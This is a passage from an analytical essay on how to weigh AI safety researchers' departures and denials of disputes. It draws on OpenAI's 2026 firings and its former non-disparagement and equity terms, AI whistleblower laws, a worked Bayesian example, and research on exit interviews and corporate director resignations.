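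The investigation ended with the removal of three outspoken critics, but this is weak evidence that it was a pretext. The investigators suspected Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and the employees most likely to be in touch with him were those who cared most about safety. An honest search for the leaker would probably have led to the same people.

Some evidence favours OpenAI. According to thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The company also had real security problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in August an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A company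 with such problems might harshly punish anyone who handled information carelessly.

A company might also punish the wrong people. After the Wall Street Journal published its longer account, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped for "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If that explanation is right, OpenAI's denial of a safety motive would be sincere and the researchers would still be innocent.

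The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but found the access far short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. METR's first alignment assessment covers a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed something broader. OpenAI therefore did not drop METR, but the fear of narrow access partly came true. This outcome is weak evidence about the firings, because Glaese had already wanted to limit what outsiders could see before the three were dismissed.

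### An earlier dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both of the Superalignment team, for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account, warns that it is only one side, and notes that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week.

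The 2026 case plainly resembles Aschenbrenner's, but he says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he had shared a document with three outside researchers and that he called it harmless brainstorming. People could then argue about whether such a document justified firing him. thezvi thinks the detail made OpenAI look worse, and the experience may have affected how the company handled the later case. If so, its silence in 2026 is hard to interpret, because it would have learned to keep quiet whether its reasons were good or bad.

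The broadest claim in OpenAI's note is that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. If Aschenbrenner's complaints about security were the real reason he was dismissed in 2024, that claim is false regardless of what happened in 2026.

### Why a company's denial is different

Unlike Schulman, OpenAI denies a motive that other people directly involved insist it had. The three researchers can only infer OpenAI's reasons, but they saw how their managers reacted to them in the months before their exits.

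A company's motive is also harder to determine than a person's, because several people usually take part in a dismissal. Suppose an investigator finds that a researcher sent a file to the wrong person. Her manager could give her a warning, but he recommends dismissal because he is tired of her complaints about testing. The executive who approves it reads only about the file. A spokesperson can then honestly say that the company fired her for mishandling information, even though she would have kept her job if she had complained less.

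The denial itself is also weak evidence, because a company would have every reason to deny firing someone for raising safety concerns whether or not it had done so. OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations in the researchers' letter proves little either, since, as thezvi observes, it would have expressed support for them in any case.

Specific facts would be more informative, but both sides have reasons to withhold them. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. If it accused the three researchers of a particular leak and couldn't prove it, they might sue, and describing the leaked material could reveal more confidential information. The researchers can't simply publish internal documents that might clear them, because doing so could be the kind of breach they deny. METR declined to comment to NPR.

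Privacy is a reason not to tell the public what Balesni did, but it doesn't justify keeping that from Balesni himself. He invited OpenAI to raise any specific concerns with him directly and predicted that it wouldn't. Fear of a lawsuit better explains why there is nothing in writing, and even an employer with a sound case can have that fear.

### The records that could settle it

Wang's part of the dispute should be the easiest to check. Records would show whether and when she asked the IT department to remove her access, and the mail server's logs might show how often she opened the executive's messages. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately, so the executive should have her report. If the records support her account, OpenAI would need to show some other offence.

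For Korbak and Balesni, the rules and permissions in force that summer matter most. If Balesni had written permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, comparing that permission with the version he sent would show whether he kept to its terms. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack may survive, but those on Signal may not. Any that were deleted can't be used to prove a leak or to clear anyone of one.

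Even proof of a breach would not settle why OpenAI fired the three. The investigation file could help, especially anything written before The Information's article appeared on 1 September. If it showed that a manager had been looking for a way to remove them in August, the leak would look like a pretext. It would also help to know what happened to the other employees whom security staff questioned. OpenAI's explanation would be less credible if some of them had used Signal in the same way, had no record of criticising the company and kept their jobs, but much more credible if it had fired people with no interest in safety for similar conduct.

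Twenty House Democrats asked for some of this in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out two employees' warnings, made months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter does not oblige OpenAI to hand over its files, but a court could order it to do so if one of the three sued.

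## What criticism costs a leaver and how that changes the value of a denial

A researcher who leaves an AI lab after a safety dispute can criticise the lab, keep quiet about the dispute or deny it. The choice depends partly on what they would lose by criticising the lab. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company or refused to promise not to. The threat also made leavers who had no complaints harder to believe, because outsiders couldn't tell them apart from people protecting their shares.

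### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are share-like claims on its profits. The units vested on a schedule, and employees generally assumed that a vested unit was theirs to keep, like salary they had already received. But because OpenAI was a private company, they could sell units only when it organised a sale, known as a tender offer. The profits were also uncertain. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for one of the companies that handled this equity, has a notice on its cover that the company may never make a profit.

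When employees received units, they agreed that they would have to sign a release of claims within 60 days of leaving to keep any that had vested. A release of claims usually just means giving up the right to sue, so few people would have worried about this term.

When someone resigned, the company sent a letter reminding them of the 60 days, and then the release itself. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers went far beyond lawsuits. Anyone who signed it promised:

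- not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a way calculated to harm its reputation;
- to keep the terms of the release secret for ever;
- not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors;
- to settle any dispute about the release in arbitration instead of in court.

The promise not to disparage OpenAI had no end date and no exception for true statements. If Dana, the invented researcher who lost an argument over testing, had signed it, she could have broken it by truthfully writing that her bosses gave her two weeks for a six-week job.

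A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, and in this one OpenAI gave leavers only the right to keep their vested units, which most of them thought they already owned. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take the units back and recover its legal fees. So a leaver who signed could still lose money over a critical interview years later.

Leavers could still give information to government agencies and take part in investigations, but they gave up any money from claims an agency pursued on their behalf. A researcher could therefore tell a regulator that a launch had been reckless but couldn't safely tell a journalist.

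OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. Vox, which obtained many of the company's documents, described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days, although the letter said 60. One former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers that instead threatened to exclude people who didn't sign from future tender offers. He would have kept his units but had no way to sell them. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

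The release did not require anyone to praise OpenAI or deny a dispute. A leaver could comply by saying nothing, so a signed release can explain why someone did not criticise the company but does not fully explain an explicit denial.

### Secret terms and Kokotajlo's refusal

The promise of secrecy covered the terms of the release itself. Leavers could discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people told anyone else. According to Vox's first report, as quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it.

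This secrecy misled outsiders more than an open ban on criticism would have. If a former employee can say "my contract doesn't let me comment", readers know not to infer much from their silence. Former OpenAI employees couldn't safely say even that, so their silence looked voluntary. Someone reading a friendly OpenAI farewell in 2023 had no reason to ask whether the writer had money at stake.

Anyone who refused to sign could reveal the arrangement, because they had not promised to keep it secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024).

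Kokotajlo did not know that OpenAI would back down. If he thought there was an even chance of losing the units, he was in effect paying about $1 million for the freedom to criticise his former employer. Few people would pay that for a freedom they didn't expect to use, so his refusal is good evidence that he seriously wanted to speak.

It would be unfair to call everyone who signed a coward or a hypocrite. Many had a few days to make a decision that affected most of their savings, and some probably had no complaints. They may have seen the ban on criticism as boilerplate.

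### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman responded the day after the report in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and should have.

Documents leaked to Vox made his second claim harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put leavers' equity at risk. Vox found Altman's signature on company documents from April 2023. The signature shows that the terms had reached the company's top management, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because chief executives do sign long contracts without reading every clause. Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, acknowledged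 that the provision dated from 2019.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the employees had signed. It also said it would not enforce their promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff, according to NBC Los Angeles, and that it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

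The release excluded mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated one, so the leavers whose views would most interest outsiders may also be the most likely to remain bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, which implies that some were not released.

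OpenAI also left partly in place the threat of excluding critics from tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. That is weaker than a promise never to exclude a critic. A cautious person with unsold units might have decided to avoid criticizing the company until the next sale.

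That summer, ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. On 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley asked Altman whether OpenAI had really removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. He also requested copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024).

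The withdrawal seems to have made some difference. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a court to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, according to Fortune (2025). Signing that accusation two years earlier would have been much riskier. But people had criticised OpenAI even under the old terms. Jan Leike published his complaint about "shiny products" on 17 May 2024, six days before the company released anyone from them.

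### Other labs and the law

Vox found no equivalent threat to vested equity at the other leading labs, but they restricted speech in other ways. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. A month later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

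Ordinary whistleblower laws offer limited help because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, they protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers that worried these employees came mostly from legal conduct. A company that releases a powerful model after a week of testing may be reckless without breaking any rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk, or from using a contract to stop them from reporting it. It covers reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

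That rule on proof matters because employers and employees often disagree about motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even under SB 53's rule, she would first need evidence that her objections contributed to her firing, and most of that evidence would be in the company's files.

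Congress has not passed a comparable law. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

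The bill's prospects are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Grassley, a Republican, will therefore lose his committee chairmanship in January. If the bill has not passed when the old Congress ends, it must start again in the new one. Its support in both parties improves its chances of returning.

Laws of this kind mainly protect reports to officials and managers, which the public rarely sees. A researcher might report a danger to California's attorney general and still post a warm farewell. Better legal protection could therefore help regulators a great deal without making farewell statements easier to interpret. Researchers are also not obliged to explain a resignation, although American disclosure rules sometimes require listed companies to report why a director quit.

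### Costs that remain

Suppose that a lab has no non-disparagement clause and follows every whistleblower law. Criticism can still be expensive.

Many leavers keep their shares, as Ilya Sutskever did when he left OpenAI. Shareholders may feel awkward about attacking the company, even though one person's criticism would rarely change a large company's value much. If the company is private, they may also worry that criticism will make their shares harder to sell. That worry should fade if the company goes public, because former employees can eventually sell without its help.

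References and future jobs are a wider problem. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and managers move between them. A researcher who criticises one employer may wonder whether the next will see her as a risk. Criticism could also make it harder to return to a former employer, as Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI.

Damage to friendships may be the hardest consequence of criticism to measure. People who work on safety at a lab often believe they are doing good there, so they may feel accused if a departing colleague writes that the company is reckless. Dana could avoid hurting the four people she hired by writing about her father's illness and leaving out the testing.

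Criticism can also benefit a leaver. Anthropic hired Leike within weeks of his public attack on OpenAI, and some nonprofits and policy groups would probably count such an attack in a candidate's favour. A critic may also gain an audience. The net harm therefore varies a lot between people, and an engineer who wants to stay at large AI companies has more to fear than a researcher moving to an advocacy group.

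### Coxon's lost shares

Economists have studied when people should believe a speaker who has something to gain. In a 1982 paper, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, in which an informed person sends a free message to someone who will act on it. They showed that such messages can still carry information, but generally less as the two people's interests move further apart. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't see which applicants are able, but education is easier for able people, so a degree can reveal ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. A costly signal like this works only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is meant to show. A leaver's denial is usually cheap talk, though giving up money can be a costly signal.

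Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested, he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their vested stock.

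The timing makes some cynical explanations less likely. If Coxon had only wanted attention, he could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same warning. He might have thought the sacrifice would bring him a bigger audience, and his post did get more than 115 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that. He might also have disliked the job, which would explain why he left early but not why he then wrote publicly that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Nolan quotes him.

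He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss at Anthropic easier to bear. But he also criticised OpenAI, so part of what he wrote went against his financial interests.

All this is evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. His main worry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would improve their own abilities. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Losing shares rather than waiting two months doesn't make that forecast more accurate, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

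Researchers who leave contented rarely get a chance to send a signal like Coxon's. One who really is leaving to teach her children to swim can't prove it by giving up money, since an angry researcher could give up the same amount. So the lack of a costly signal should not count against a denial.

### What the cost does to a denial

If leavers could lose something by criticizing a lab, that changes how we should read their denials. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that 100 safety researchers leave a lab, and that a safety dispute contributed to 40 of the exits. Before reading a researcher's farewell, we should put the chance that a dispute contributed to their exit at 40%.

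Each leaver denies that there was a dispute, criticises the lab, or stays silent about whether there was one, perhaps giving another reason for leaving. Of the 60 with no dispute, 36 (60%) deny one and 24 (40%) stay silent. Leavers risk fairly little by criticising this lab, so of the 40 with a dispute, 12 (30%) deny it, 16 (40%) stay silent and 12 (30%) criticise the lab.

There are 48 denials in all, and 12 come from people with a dispute:

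12 ÷ (12 + 36) = 25%

A denial therefore lowers the estimated probability of a dispute from 40% to 25%, because people without a dispute are twice as likely to deny one (60%) as people with a dispute (30%).

Now suppose that the lab makes criticism expensive. The same 40 people still have a dispute, but 50% of them deny it, 40% stay silent and only 10% criticise. They now write 20 denials. The contented leavers write 36, as before:

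20 ÷ (20 + 36) ≈ 36%

The denial has become much weaker evidence because other leavers now have too much to lose by being honest. This makes contented leavers less credible, although they have done nothing differently.

If criticism is impossible, 60% of the people with a dispute deny it and 40% stay silent. They write 24 of the 60 denials, or 40%, which is the same as their share of all leavers. People with and without a dispute now deny one equally often, so a denial is no evidence of whether a leaver had one.

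Silence leaves the estimate at 40% in all three cases because 40% of each group stays silent. There are always 16 silent people with a dispute and 24 without, and 16 ÷ 40 is 40%. This follows from the numbers chosen and isn't a general rule about silence.

Many people whom a lab prevents from criticising it might prefer silence to a lie, and OpenAI's old release allowed them to stay silent. Suppose that criticism is expensive again and that, of those with a dispute, only 10% criticise, 30% deny the dispute, and the other 60%, who would otherwise have criticised, stay silent. The last row of the table shows the result.

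| Cost of criticism | Denials, silences and criticisms from the 40 with a dispute | Chance of a dispute after a denial | Chance of a dispute after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12, 16, 12 | 25% | 40% |
| High, and would-be critics deny | 20, 16, 4 | 36% | 40% |
| Criticism impossible, and would-be critics deny | 24, 16, 0 | 40% | 40% |
| High, and would-be critics stay silent | 12, 24, 4 | 25% | 50% |

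In that last case, a denial is as informative as it was when criticism carried little penalty, but silence is now a reason to suspect that the person left over safety. A denial's value depends on how many people would lie to avoid the penalty. Most people would rather leave something out than lie, so a restrictive lab probably falls between the second row and the last.

Counting critics can also mislead. When leavers in the example had more to lose by criticizing the lab, the number of critics fell from 12 to 4, but the number of people with a dispute stayed at 40. An outsider who counted only the critics would have thought that people at the lab had become happier.

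A denial does not raise the estimate above 40% in any of these cases. It might if a lab made only its critics sign a statement, but a general ban on criticism is not evidence that a lab does this. Someone who learns that a leaver signed OpenAI's old release should give less weight to that person's denial, but has no reason to treat it as a hidden admission that safety was the reason.

The date of an exit is therefore useful evidence. Dave Willner left OpenAI in July 2023, when the company still threatened leavers' vested equity. He gave family reasons and didn't mention a dispute, so he counts as silent. The threat makes his silence a little more suspicious, though the details he gave still make his explanation more believable.

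Schulman left in August 2024, about two and a half months after OpenAI had said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers. He was joining Anthropic, which had just hired Leike after Leike's much harsher farewell to OpenAI, so criticising OpenAI was unlikely to endanger Schulman's new job. He still had friends to consider, and as a co-founder he may have held shares or negotiated a mutual clause. But he probably had less to fear from criticising the company than most people who left before him, so his denial deserves more weight than it would have a year earlier.

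## Resignation studies from other fields

People in other fields also have reasons to be tactful when they leave a job. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have compared the reasons people give for leaving with other evidence, such as what they say later or what happens to the company afterwards. Their subjects include nurses, university staff and company directors. The results suggest that people often soften their reasons, but how often they do so is much less clear.

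### Exit interviews and later surveys

In an exit interview, a manager, personnel officer or outside consultant asks a departing employee why they are leaving. Employers hope to learn about problems they can fix, such as poor training or a harsh manager. But the employee may not be candid if the interviewer is that manager or someone who will later write them a reference.

In 1969 Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons leavers gave in exit interviews with those they gave in later questionnaires. The reasons matched only weakly, and the leavers seemed to have held back opinions in the interviews. Two years later Hinrichs published a study of professional employees, who probably resemble AI researchers more than most workers do. He found no significant correlation between the mix of reasons given in managers' interviews and the mix given in questionnaires the personnel department mailed afterwards.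 He compared the group's reasons as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many people gave different reasons the second time.

In 1985, Zarandona and Camuso reportedly found that about 18 months after leaving a job, people blamed pay less and their supervisors more than they had when they left. Pay is a convenient reason to give in an exit interview because it offends nobody present, and "ready for something new" is similarly convenient in an AI researcher's farewell.

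The later answer may not be the true one. After 18 months on a higher salary, someone may forget how much she wanted it, and people with a grudge may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire. Both answers can also be honest, since an employee who started looking because of a bad supervisor and left for a better-paid offer could give either reason. Still, we would expect a shift in this direction if people play down conflict with their bosses while they are leaving.

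Another weakness of exit interviews is that they leave out the people who stay. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews with hospital nurses who resigned during one year against a panel study, which followed nurses over time and included both those who resigned and those who stayed. If 40% of departing nurses complain about night shifts, but so do 40% of the nurses who stay, then night shifts may explain none of the resignations. Fear of AI may likewise not explain resignations from the labs, since Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger shared it and only Coxon left.

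Employers' files are also an unreliable check on why people leave. In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Campion (1991) studied a year of departures from a university, using data from 325 former employees, 568 supervisors, 418 replacements and the personnel files. He judged the university's records deficient. A file may only repeat the polite reason an employee gave, in which case it will match the employee's account even if the real reason was different.

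### What companies must disclose about directors and auditors

An ordinary employee's reasons for leaving are private, but American securities rules give less privacy to the directors of listed companies, who oversee the managers on behalf of shareholders.

Listed companies report important events to the SEC on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. Item 5.02(a) applies if a director resigned "because of a disagreement" with the company over its "operations, policies or practices" and an executive officer knows of the disagreement (PwC, *Section 217. Item 5.02*). The company must then briefly describe the disagreement that it believes caused the resignation "in whole or in part" (quoted by the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer).

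Suppose that Dana, the invented researcher who lost an argument over testing, had been a director. Because of the words "in part", her company would have had to report the argument if it believed the argument had contributed to her resignation, even if her father's illness was her main reason for leaving. But if she had told nobody how much the argument had soured her, the company could honestly have reported nothing.

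Directors also have a right of reply under the SEC's *Form 8-K*. The company must show the director its description by the day it files it. The director can respond with a letter saying whether they agree and, if not, what they think is wrong. The company must file that letter too, along with anything the director had already written to it about the circumstances of leaving.

SEC staff read the rule broadly. Their guidance, which PwC reproduces, cites the SEC's 2007 case against Hewlett-Packard and applies the rule to a director who objects to how the chairman and the rest of the board handled another director's suspected leak. By that standard, the rule would probably also cover a dispute over how OpenAI searched for its leaker in 2026, if the person who resigned over it were a director.

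The rule also has gaps. According to PwC's *Section 117. Item 5.02*, a company that decides not to renominate a director does not have to file a report unless the director resigns on hearing the news. A company can also report only what it knows, so it can accurately say it knows of no disagreement whether or not it asked the director why he left. A July 2026 filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, states that director David Rosa gave no reason in his resignation notice and that, to the company's knowledge, he did not resign over a disagreement.

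The rule for auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books, is tougher. When a listed company changes its auditor, Item 4.01 of the form and the regulation behind it require the company to state whether it had any serious disagreement with the former auditor over accounting or the audit in roughly the past two years. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with that statement, and file the letter. Both sides therefore go on record, knowing that the other can contradict them.

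The auditor rule also covers more disagreements. A company that changes auditors must report a serious disagreement with the former auditor even if it had nothing to do with the change. If a similar rule had applied to Dana's job, her employer would have had to disclose the argument over testing even if she had left entirely because of her father. Readers could then have judged whether the argument mattered.

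None of this would apply to most AI safety researchers, even if their employers went public. A publicly traded OpenAI would have to explain a disagreement that led one of its directors to resign. It would also have to report when its chief executive or a few other top officers left, but not why. That requirement would not normally cover a head of safety systems such as Johannes Heidecke, and it certainly would not cover Tomek Korbak.

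### How often companies report a disagreement

Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings from S&P 500 companies, dated from 2016 to 2024. The filings reported 3,825 resignations, of which only four (0.1%) cited a disagreement over operations, policies or practices. In these cases, the conflict had often become public before the company filed.

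The true share of disagreements was almost certainly higher. Eckstein and Granov give the example of Peter Thiel, who left the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022. Meta's filing mentioned no disagreement, but later reports said that Thiel had objected to its plans for the metaverse, a virtual world, at a board meeting before he left. These reports are good evidence of a dispute, but weaker evidence that it contributed to his exit. A stronger example is Dave Morton, who quit as Tesla's chief accounting officer after less than a month. He cited no concerns at the time, but later reports said he felt that Elon Musk and other executives had neglected his concerns about taking the company private.

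However, Morton was not a director, so the rule on disagreements did not require Tesla to explain why he left. The same is probably true of many people in the sample, because Eckstein and Granov counted senior executives as well as directors. Their 0.1% figure therefore makes directors look more secretive than they are. Eckstein and Granov recommend changing the rule for senior executives too, which could close the gap.

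Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, found many more disputes by studying resignations in which the director had written a letter. Among about 1,100 such resignations from 1994 to 2006, they identified 181 (about 16%) that arose from a dispute, according to Gerdes, in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a draft of the study. Share prices fell significantly, on average, when news of a dispute came out. The companies with disputes had also been performing poorly and were more likely to lose their stock-market listing in the following year.

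A director who writes a letter probably has a complaint, so 16% is likely too high for directors in general. The disputes also came from just 80 small companies, as Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz note in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015). The real figure could be almost anywhere between 0.1% and 16%.

Such counts also depend heavily on what triggers disclosure. Until August 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute only if the director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. After that, the company had to disclose the dispute if one of its officers knew it was the reason for the resignation. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, point out that more than 42% of the cases in an early version of Agrawal and Chen's sample, which ran from 1995 to 2006, fell in its last two years. The new rule seems a more likely explanation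 than a sudden rise in disputes, although directors may have quarrelled more after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

### Whether the harmless reasons are true

*The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010) opens with two resignations from Ford's board in October 2008, during the financial crisis. The outside directors who left were Sir John Bond, chairman of Vodafone, and Jorma Ollila, chairman of Nokia. Ford said that both had significant responsibilities at their own companies and had recently taken on work advising governments. Both men did have demanding jobs, but they might have found time for Ford if it had been thriving.

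Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to answer that kind of question for many directors at once in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*. Independent directors don't work for the company, but their reputations can suffer if it gets into trouble while they are on the board. They see private information, so they can leave before the trouble becomes public. They also have good reasons not to say why they left, since they may own shares, want seats on other boards or do business with people at the company.

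According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, an early version of the study sorted 900 director departures between 2004 and 2007 into four categories by stated reason, one of which was disagreement. If the reasons were reliable, companies whose directors left over a disagreement should have done worse afterwards than companies whose directors gave a harmless explanation. But in another draft, *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues found no relation between the category and company performance. Resignations in every category were followed by more lawsuits.

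The published version concludes that directors hide their motives behind "benign and unverifiable" reasons. Investors seem to suspect this and react badly when a director resigns, but they generally underreact.

This is good evidence that some directors hide something, but it can't show which ones, and it doesn't show that they lie. A director who sits on three boards may really be too busy, and will naturally leave the board that is about to need the most work. "I'm too busy" is then true, even though she would have stayed if the company had been healthy. Similarly, an AI researcher who truthfully says she wants hands-on work might have stayed in management if she hadn't kept losing arguments over launches.

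Some evidence suggests that directors who say they are leaving because they are busy usually mean it. Dewally and Peck compared 52 outside directors' resignations announced in the press between 1990 and 2003 with unannounced director departures at 52 companies. In half of the announced cases, the director cited other commitments, health or family. The other directors criticised the company, left in circumstances that suggested conflict, or gave no reason.

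Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% over three days after the resignations that suggested conflict, but did not fall on average after those of directors who said they were busy. In a larger sample of 109 resignation announcements of all kinds, prices rose by 1.64% after the ones in which directors said they were busy, though the rise was only marginally significant. The companies these directors left showed some weakness in performance. But Dewally and Peck found no sign that the companies overpaid their bosses or inflated their earnings, as they might have if the directors had been covering for bad management.

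With only 26 announcements in each half, Dewally and Peck's study could easily have missed moderate differences. It also relied partly on investors' reactions in the first few days, which Bar-Hava and colleagues think are too small. The larger study therefore deserves more weight on whether directors leave things out. But Dewally and Peck give a good reason not to assume that every director who claims to be busy is fleeing trouble at the company.

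They also found that directors who left without an announcement were typically about 65 and retiring, while those who announced their exit were in their mid-fifties and still had careers to protect. Someone who is still working has a reason to reassure people that nothing is wrong, whether or not anything is. Most AI researchers who leave a lab also have years of work ahead of them, so offering an explanation is not suspicious in itself.

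### Exits that nobody expected

In their 2015 paper, Fahlenbrach and colleagues ignored the reasons directors gave for leaving and looked only at whether their departures were predictable. They followed independent directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 and recorded 7,154 departures. They used facts such as age, other jobs, attendance at meetings and the company's recent performance to estimate how likely each director was to stay another year. If the estimate was above 75% but the director left, they called the departure a surprise. About 30% of departures were surprises, and retirement explained many of the others.

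Surprise departures tended to come before bad news. The table shows how often various kinds of bad news occurred in a twelve-month period, and how much the risk rose after a surprise departure.

| Event in the next 12 months | Average risk | Added risk after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its earnings because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
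| Share price falls extremely sharply in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Expected departures did not add to the risk, which makes it less likely that companies suffer whenever they lose a director. A sudden loss might still do more harm than a planned one, so Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 directors who had died, because deaths are sudden but are not a response to a company's problems. They found no significant increase in trouble after the deaths and concluded that directors more probably leave because they see trouble coming. With so few deaths, the test could have missed a modest effect, so this conclusion is likely but not proven.

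The added risk is also small. A director's surprise departure raises the company's chance of a bad event in the next year from about 19% to about 22%. Some directors may have left over problems that never became public, but most surprise departures are probably not signs of scandal.

John Schulman's exit from Anthropic after only five months would surely count as a surprise. That is a reason to be curious about it, but he said he had found another opportunity extremely compelling, and good offers can arrive unexpectedly.

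### From boardrooms to AI labs

None of these researchers sampled AI safety staff, so anyone who applies their results to the labs has to judge which pressures also exist there. Politeness and the need for references surely do. Eckstein and Granov argue that directors who resign in protest also risk being known as "troublemakers" and losing future board seats, and a researcher who hopes to work at another leading lab may have a similar fear.

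In 2013 a Delaware court decided two cases, Puda Coal and Fuqi, that left corporate directors worried about personal liability if they resign from a troubled company. A director who announces that he is leaving over misconduct also admits that he knew about it. Safety researchers don't owe shareholders a director's duties. Their legal worries come mostly from their contracts, and OpenAI relaxed its contracts in May 2024.

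A director who fears a scandal can protect his reputation by leaving early and quietly, but a researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone is no safer after resigning. That gives her a stronger motive to speak up, or else to stay and argue. But she may also keep quiet out of moral conviction, if she thinks the safety team she is leaving does vital work and doesn't want to weaken it by attacking the company.

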